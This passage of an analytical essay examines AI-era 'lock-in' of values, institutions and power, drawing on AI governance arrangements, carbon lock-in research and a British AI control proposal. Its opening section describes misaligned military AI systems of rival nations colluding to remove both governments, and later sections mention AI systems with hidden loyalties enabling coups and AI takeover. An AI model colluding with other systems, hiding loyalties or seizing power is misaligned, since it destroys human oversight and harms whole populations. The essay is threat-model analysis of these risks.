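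A treaty like this could lock in a rule without shared values or a single ruler over both kingdoms. It might also help keep each king in power by removing a foreign enemy, historically one of the main threats to his throne. MacAskill also thinks that individual countries could use AI to make their own constitutions permanent, provided that each kept a stable share of world power. Creed, law and army could then merge within each kingdom, while only the treaty connected the two kingdoms. A treaty could also have an expiry date, and MacAskill does not assume that all such agreements would last indefinitely.

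A treaty enforced by AI systems is vulnerable if those systems are misaligned. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, warns that rival countries are likely to train their military AI in broadly similar ways. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments, even if they had different goals. If the treaty put one jointly designed system into both armies and that system were misaligned, it could do this without needing another system to cooperate. The treaty would then have ended the rivalry by creating the single holder of power that both sides had wanted to avoid.

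### Beliefs that nobody chose

Values might also become fixed without any ruler or rule to fix them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop between language models and their users. The models learn from what people write, people adopt some of what the models tell them, and the next models learn from those people. The paper defines lock-in as a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

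Their mathematical model has a group of users and one AI system, all estimating the same unknown number. Each user makes noisy measurements in private. The AI system combines everyone's current beliefs and announces the result, which the users then combine with their own measurements. The users mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice and become more confident, the AI system includes that added confidence in its next announcement, and the loop repeats.

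The outcome depends on trust. Let *a* be the weight that the AI system gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives the AI system's, where 1 means as much weight as one's own. The group goes wrong if

number of users × *a* × *b* > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.12, the product is 1.44. Each round trip multiplies the weight of old beliefs by 1.44, so after ten trips they have 38 times their original weight. New measurements have too little weight to correct them, and the answer is determined by whatever the early measurements happened to show. With both weights at 0.08, the product is 0.64, so old beliefs fall to about 1 per cent of their original weight after ten trips and the group finds the truth. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times on either side of the threshold. At 0.9 the group's estimates approached the right number, and at 1.1 the group became confident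 in a wrong number in every run.

The threshold looks easy to cross, but the researchers note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. Fact-checking would also weaken the loop, and so would AI systems that learn from sources other than people. Because the unknown number in the model has a right answer and a moral question may not, the model describes false beliefs better than it describes values.

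The researchers also simulated the loop with a language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. It played 100 people with opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had betrayed her own ideals by staying on the Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis. It also played an expert that based its views on theirs without their knowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinion on all four topics converged near an extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The Ginsburg debate began evenly balanced and ended at about 0.9 after 200 rounds. But the simulated people never received new evidence, and the researchers told them to consult the expert and how much to trust it, whereas real people might argue back or stop asking.

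For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the users' concepts were, focusing on the 2.5 per cent most closely related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

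In a second test, the researchers looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new model version. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, though one result depended on the choice of measure. They then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, allowing for differences between individuals. Variety fell after new versions on all six measures, but only two falls were statistically significant.

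These results are suggestive at most. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and any of those differences could change what people type. The researchers say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not what they think about them. It could therefore count users as alike when they discuss abortion from opposite sides, or as diverse when they agree about abortion but discuss different subjects. The chats also cover only one year, far short of the thousands of years that lock-in might last.

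The hypothesis still describes a real possibility that the scenario of an AGI-based institution doesn't cover. A belief could become dominant without anyone in the loop wanting it to, and it could outlast governments of every kind. A company that trains the models could try to break the loop, for example by changing its training data. But it would first have to notice the problem, which is harder if its staff have come to share the belief.

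### OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026

No company yet resembles an AGI-based institution. But leading AI developers already write down values for their models, set rules for their own governance and give certain people control, so we can examine whether the three change together.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company cut much of the document's detailed guidance on style and reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The stated values changed without a shift in power, since OpenAI controlled the models before and after. OpenAI can still rewrite these values, unlike the founders in *AGI and Lock-in*, who store theirs in a form that their successors cannot rewrite.

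The new document is also closer to the second row of the table of goals than to the first. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and it says models should serve what people value within boundaries that OpenAI sets. A model that followed it perfectly would change its behaviour as people's wishes changed, but OpenAI would still decide the boundaries.

Anthropic has divided control of the company itself. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a day after it raised $81.3 billion in what *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) describes as the largest public offering on record. The new shareholders have almost no say in running it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven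 co-founders hold, through a company of their own, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

The two kinds of control also end differently. The founders lose theirs once their number in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, so resignations, quarrels or deaths could end it. The trust's power has no end date, although a later amendment could change it. The trust's institutional power could therefore outlast the founders' personal power, but neither arrangement by itself fixes the values of Anthropic's models.

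This division relies on people outside the arrangement. If the founders ignored the trust, directors could object, employees could refuse to cooperate and a court could intervene. If AI systems did the employees' work and obeyed only the founders, employees could no longer act as a check. A government that depended on the same systems might also find it hard to enforce a court's ruling. The founders would then control the company alone, even though its documents still divided control between them and the trust.

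## Whether one word for all three leads strategy astray

A planner who tries to keep the future open by reducing lock-in in general could reduce one kind and make another easier. In the imaginary kingdom, the planner would want a ruling family that can lose the throne, a constitution that people can amend and a creed that they can abandon. But if one article of the constitution forbids the king to punish heretics, making the constitution easier to amend would also make it easier for him to remove that article and fix the creed for good.

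### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this problem the *lock-in paradox*. Preventing a thorough lock-in of values may require locking in some institutions and ideas. He hopes for a morally exploratory world, in which many moral views coexist and the better-argued ones gradually prevail. He doesn't think such a world would arise on its own, because the ideologies whose followers were best at conquering and silencing rivals would crowd out the rest. It would need lasting institutions that protect free speech and prevent domination.

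Much of the paradox comes from using "lock-in" for two things. Making a law permanent so that beliefs can change is not a contradiction. But a planner told only to reduce lock-in has reason both to support the law and to oppose it.

Using separate words removes only part of the difficulty. A permanent right to free speech also restricts values, since nobody could fully live by a creed that requires silencing heretics. The kingdom would have locked in some tolerance to keep other moral questions open, and someone would have to decide how much was enough.

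Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming anyway, open-minded values are better than narrow-minded ones, but that "transparently removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better". Transparency matters because people who know that no rival can lock in its values have less reason to race to do so first. They would need a guarantee, though, and would trust it only if it were very hard to withdraw, so keeping values as open as possible may depend on an unusually rigid institution.

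An earlier post in the same Crooked Timber series criticizes MacAskill for neglecting institutions of this kind. According to the post, he treats technology as the cause of value lock-in, but anyone who fears rigidity should study the practices that prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity. This is a fair criticism of the book's emphasis, although the paradox shows that MacAskill saw the need for such institutions.

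### Six measures

The paradox would matter less if it arose only in rare cases. The table covers six measures that someone worried about lock-in might support. Its entries are judgements about their most likely effects, which nobody has measured.

| Measure | Values | Institutions | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term limits for rulers | Loosens a little, since successors may think differently | Tightens, because the limit must be hard to repeal | Loosens for individuals, less so for a party or family |
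| Expiry dates on laws | Little direct effect | Loosens | Tightens for anyone who can block renewal |
| Spreading control of computing power | Loosens, since more views have resources behind them | Mixed: nobody can impose rules, but new ones are harder to agree | Loosens |
| AI systems built to accept later revision | Loosens the systems' own values | Loosens any rules the systems enforce | Tightens for whoever may revise them |
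| A permanent ban on some weapons | Little direct effect | Tightens | Mixed: prevents some conquests but protects existing rulers |
| Delaying claims to space resources | Loosens, by leaving time to reflect | Tightens until the delay ends | Loosens, by denying the first arrivals a permanent advantage |

None of the six loosens all three. The delay in space comes closest, because the rule it tightens is temporary.

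Some of the measures also undermine one another. If every law expires after twenty years, so does the law that limits a president to two terms. A popular president with enough allies in parliament could then end the limit by blocking its renewal, without having to repeal it.

The conflict between values and power is clearest in AI systems that accept revision. Suppose the kingdom's army consists of such systems. If the creed turns out to be mistaken, people can correct the army's goals, which would be impossible if its founders had made them permanent. But whoever has the authority to correct the army can also order it to seize parliament. An army that refused all revision would resist usurpers and reformers alike. Requiring the king, parliament and the courts to approve each revision would spread the authority, but it would also make corrections slower and easier to block.

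### Why spreading power can prevent a ban

Suppose that a new weapon could destroy civilisation, that anyone with enough computing power could design it, and that a ban works only if every holder of that much computing power agrees to it. Each holder has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the rest. With five holders, the ban has a 77 per cent chance of success. With twenty, the chance falls to 36 per cent, and with a hundred, to about 0.6 per cent. Each holder is as likely to agree as before, but there are more who might refuse.

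Real decisions would not be independent. Holders might agree because others had, or refuse because one rival had refused. The example still shows why a planner can't assume that "spread power" and "ban the weapon" will help each other.

The holders could let a majority impose the ban instead of requiring unanimity. If each of a hundred holders were 95 per cent likely to agree, they would almost certainly produce a majority. But the majority would need the means to inspect and, if necessary, overpower any holder who refused. A body with those means would have much of the concentrated power that spreading computing power among many holders was meant to prevent.

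Another option is to agree on the ban while only a few can build the weapon, and to spread power afterwards. Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire such weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was withdrawing, but the great majority of countries have kept the promise.

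The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also wrote the military ranking of the 1960s into law. Its first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. People could welcome that decision because they worried about nuclear war, or regret it because they worried about permanent privileges for five states. Both groups could call the extension "lock-in", but the word doesn't help them settle their disagreement.

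The conflict is milder when the world could survive some violations of a ban. If one country ignored a ban on a battlefield weapon, the rest could respond. The case for central enforcement is much stronger when a single use of a weapon could kill everyone. A planner therefore needs to know how many violations the world could survive before deciding how widely to spread power.

### Why entrenching a check entrenches its drafters' mistakes

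The other conflict arises within a single document. Suppose the kingdom's constitution contains a useful check on the king, an independent court, and also a serious mistake that nobody has noticed. If amendments are easy, each decade the king has a 10 per cent chance of abolishing the court and reformers have a 30 per cent chance of correcting the mistake. If amendments are hard, those chances fall to 1 per cent and 3 per cent.

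| Amendment | Chance that the court survives a century | Chance that the mistake survives a century |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 35% | 3% |
| Hard | 90% | 74% |
| Impossible | 100% | 100% |

A constitution that is hard to amend protects the court very well, but it also protects the mistake. The difference in how well the two are protected narrows as amendment gets harder, and disappears when the constitution can't be changed at all. AI enforcement could make such a constitution possible in practice.

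The framers of the American constitution, for example, gave every state two senators to protect small states from large ones, and the amendment article forbids depriving any state of its equal vote without its consent. California now has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming and the same number of senators. People disagree about whether this is a mistake, but those who think it is have to overcome a clause the framers wrote to prevent the change they want. The same article also protected the import of slaves from amendment, but only until 1808, while the protection of equal votes has no end date.

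One response is to make amendment harder in one direction only. Parliament could restrict the king by a simple majority but would need three quarters of the vote to free him from a restriction. This would help if the mistake in the constitution had nothing to do with the king, but it would fail if the mistake were a check on him. For example, the drafters might have given a council of nobles a veto over the king, and the nobles might have used it to block the abolition of serfdom. Removing the veto would repair the constitution, but it would also release the king from a restriction, so it would need three quarters of the vote.

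Rigid constitutions also tend not to last as long, perhaps because people who can't amend a constitution eventually replace it. If AI systems prevented anyone from replacing it, people would have no way to change it.

A planner could decide such cases by asking which error would be harder to undo. A king who escaped every check and gained a loyal AI army might never lose power, whereas people could still campaign against an unfair senate. That is a reason to entrench limits on power first, and as few details as possible. But this argument compares how reversible different outcomes are, which requires one concept that covers them all.

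### How researchers divided carbon lock-in

Climate researchers have already tried dividing one form of lock-in into parts. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh attributed continued dependence on fossil fuels to a single system of technologies and institutions that support each other. Once in place, such a system is hard to displace and can shut out alternatives.

Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, divided this dependence into three types:

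| Type | What keeps it going | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and technology | Power plants and street layouts last for decades, and owners want their money back | A carbon price, early retirement, or better choices before building starts |
| Institutions | Companies that gain from existing rules spend some of the gain on defending them | Support for rival industries, and new laws ready for the moment a crisis makes change possible |
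| Behaviour | Habits need no thought, and social norms reward them | Interventions when people move house or change jobs |

The division helped researchers measure parts of the problem. Seto and colleagues report an estimate that existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if each operated for 40 years in total, but only 98 billion if each operated for 20. Another study estimated that making early replacement worthwhile would require a carbon price of up to $100 a tonne for coal-fired power plants and more than $1,000 for cars with combustion engines. A carbon tax that closed the power plants might therefore leave the cars on the road.

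Habits need a different approach. Information campaigns meant to change attitudes have done little to change how people travel. In one study, researchers gave drivers a free bus pass for a month. A month after the pass ran out, the drivers were still taking the bus more often than before. But the evidence is limited. A review of 77 studies of travel behaviour rated fewer than a fifth as methodologically strong, and only half of those found a reduction in car use.

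Seto and colleagues also separate lock-in by accident from lock-in by design. Technologies often become entrenched through early events that nobody planned, like the adoption of the QWERTY keyboard. Institutions usually become entrenched because powerful people want them to. A planner dealing with accidental lock-in may only have to show people a better option. Doing so would be of little use against an oil company that already knew the alternatives and profited from blocking them. The same distinction applies to the long-term future, where a belief might spread through AI systems without anyone intending it, while a dictator would lock in a creed on purpose.

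Despite these differences, Seto and colleagues don't recommend working on each type separately, because they argue that weakening one tends to strengthen the others. Car companies lobbied for roads, suburbs grew around the roads, and suburban residents came to depend on cars and resist public transport. A city that only bought more buses would meet opposition from voters, planners and manufacturers.

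Their German example shows that hardening isn't inevitable. A law that rewarded investment in renewable energy created new companies, which then lobbied for more support. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the law. Their failure reassured investors, and renewable energy grew even faster.

The lock-in paradox appears here too, on a smaller scale. Seto and colleagues suggest designing climate policies to last indefinitely, to become stricter over time or to require unanimity for repeal. They also call for institutional review, because many of the policies behind today's carbon lock-in seemed beneficial when governments adopted them. These suggestions are in tension, because under a unanimity rule one beneficiary's vote could block repeal even if a review found a serious fault.

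### What the division of carbon lock-in missed

Seto and colleagues don't include power among their three types of lock-in. They discuss powerful companies at length, but mostly as a cause of institutional lock-in. A reader could therefore work through their table, reform the rules and overlook that the same people might control whatever came next.

Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, reviewed how eight fields, from economics to the study of farming societies, explain why people get stuck. They found that much of the literature on lock-in concentrates on technology, with too little analysis of who gains. A palm-oil company may profit greatly from an arrangement under which a small farmer loses his land. Calling the arrangement "suboptimal" hides that it is optimal for the company, which will probably defend it.

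They list ten sources of lock-in, including infrastructure, formal rules, available capital, consumer habits and capture by elites. They argue that narrow explanations lead to narrow remedies. Researchers who attribute a problem to technology are likely to propose a new technology, even when the real obstacle is something else, such as a landlord.

Goldstein and colleagues also warn of "path hopping". Farmers who gave up palm oil might plant another cash crop and remain in the same system of industrial agriculture for export. The political equivalent has occurred in countries where a new elite replaced the old one and then adopted its worst practices, which a planner who counted only changes of ruler would wrongly record as a success.

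Whether something is locked in can also depend on the scale and time span considered. A smallholder may be able to switch crops more easily than a national industry that has invested heavily in mills. Flood defences in the Netherlands protected people and helped the economy for a long time, but eventually destabilised the river delta. Similarly, a rule that kept the kingdom's future open for a century might close it over a thousand years, so anyone who judged the rule only by its first effects would overrate it.

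These two reviews are a useful precedent, but they don't test whether dividing lock-in led governments to better policies. Goldstein and colleagues found limited evidence of anyone escaping lock-in by any method. Carbon lock-in is also easier to compare across its forms, because researchers can express the effects of a power plant, a tax law and a commuting habit in tonnes of carbon, whereas nobody has a common unit for values, constitutions and dynasties.

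### Dividing lock-in by route

Planners could instead classify lock-in by how it might come about. AI systems might take control. A small group might use AI to stage a coup, or a war between great powers might leave one state in charge. Democracies might decay, a few companies might acquire most of the wealth, or people might gradually lose influence as machines take over their work.

This division is appealing in practice because each route suggests something that can be done about it. Auditors can look for AI systems with hidden loyalties, which might prevent a coup. Diplomats can work on agreements that make war less likely. AI companies can commit to sharing exceptional profits, which addresses the concentration of wealth. None of them has to decide first whether the result would be a lock-in of values, institutions or power.

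But a list of routes can mix causes with outcomes. Concentrated power, an obvious entry, need not be bad if whoever holds it has good values, and dispersed power could also end in catastrophe if rival AI systems threatened terrible harm to get their way. A list of ways to lose control can also leave out the serious possibility that people might keep control of AI, give it exactly the values they intended, and turn out to be wrong about those values.

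The objection shows that concentrated power is better classed as a danger than as a harm in itself. It is still a reasonable target for planners, just as smoking is for doctors even though some smokers live to ninety. Planners can't inspect a future ruler's values in advance, and MacAskill has given reasons to expect that the people who seize power will be worse than average. A benevolent ruler might also change, with nobody left to object.

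### What the single word is still good for

The strongest practical reason to keep a broad term is that it stops people from treating extinction as the only permanent loss. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. If he is right, a planner who worked only on survival would neglect most of what this century may settle.

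MacAskill also questions how final extinction would be. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. Extinction would then partly determine who lives here, much as a struggle between great powers determines who governs. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate how the broad category lets us compare an extinction, a dictatorship and a badly drafted treaty by how long their effects would last and how much they would matter.

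A broad term also encourages specialists to check one another's work. Suppose one team in the kingdom protects free debate, another strengthens the constitution and a third limits the family's wealth. The constitutional team might entrench property rights that prevent the third from doing its job. Each team could meet its own targets while the family became impossible to remove.

Some measures help with all three kinds of lock-in without anyone having to tell them apart or explain how they are connected. Delay is the best example. A government that postpones an irrevocable decision, such as one about space, leaves more time to discover moral errors, repair the rules and challenge whoever would have benefited.

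But somebody must enforce a delay, and a country that is ahead on Earth might use the time to extend its lead. A twenty-year pause on space settlement would help a rising dictatorship that won control of the launch sites in year nineteen. A planner who can't tell which kind of lock-in is getting closer during the pause won't know whether the pause is working.

MacAskill's more recent work partly replaces the negative aim with a positive one. *Better Futures*, the series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, recommends practical work such as preventing an AI-enabled autocracy, agreeing on the governance of space before a race to settle it, and deciding what character AI systems should have. In *Viatopia* (January 2026), he describes a society that is well placed to reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Unlike a utopia, a viatopia is an intermediate stage.

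This aim is a better guide than "reduce lock-in" because it permits some things to be permanent. A planner can keep a free press or a weapons ban if it would leave society better able to find and correct its mistakes. But the aim doesn't remove the conflicts in the table. Two people who both wanted a viatopia could still disagree about whether to spread computing power or secure the weapons ban first, and they would need to discuss values, institutions and power separately to explain why.

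### Britain's proposal to keep humans in control

A current proposal shows how much the distinction matters. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The announcement, Prime Minister’s Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails. Each would fix something and leave something else open:

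| Guardrail | What it would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what we want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | No AI system has the final say | Which people "we" are |
| Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents | A duty to disclose | What anyone does with the information |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | A check on AI companies | Any similar check on governments |
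| AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | A limit on who may use it | Who decides which actors are bad |

The proposal would therefore fix one fact about power, that humans hold it, along with some institutions to protect that fact. It would leave values almost entirely open, as well as how many humans share the power. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army would satisfy the central principle, since a human would be in control.

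The four guardrails do not include a requirement for elected governments, although Burnham did say that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", a condition that would exclude the dictator. Adding that condition would be hard because the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose national leaders do not face competitive elections. The compact could lose signatures it needs, which is the same conflict as the one between spreading power and agreeing on a ban.

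Part of the proposal could concentrate power. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026), the Prime Minister says developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". It is sensible to keep dangerous models from criminals, but the same rule gives whoever chooses the good actors a great deal of influence, and their choice might be hard to challenge once those excluded had fallen far behind. Earlier in the year, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (2026) had named wealth and power becoming "concentrated in fewer hands" as a danger of removing guardrails completely, but none of the November guardrails addresses that danger directly.

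The independent experts could help if governments gave them a broad enough task. Burnham suggested that they might work inside the AI companies. There they could look for hidden loyalties to an executive or a president, as well as for systems that disobey everyone. How much they helped would depend largely on what they could publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

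It is also unclear whether governments could keep the promise. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). In a letter Burnham read to the committee, the institute also said, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. If there were no way to check compliance, a permanent rule would mainly restrain the governments that intended to follow it.

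The word "always" raises the lock-in paradox again. Human control keeps options open in a way AI control may not, because people can hand power to machines later but may never get it back. Taken literally, though, the principle would bind people a thousand years from now who had reflected carefully and wanted to share power with digital minds. The compact could allow for this by adding "unless people decide otherwise through a fair process". But then a government that wanted to hand its army to machines next year would only need to claim that its process had been fair.
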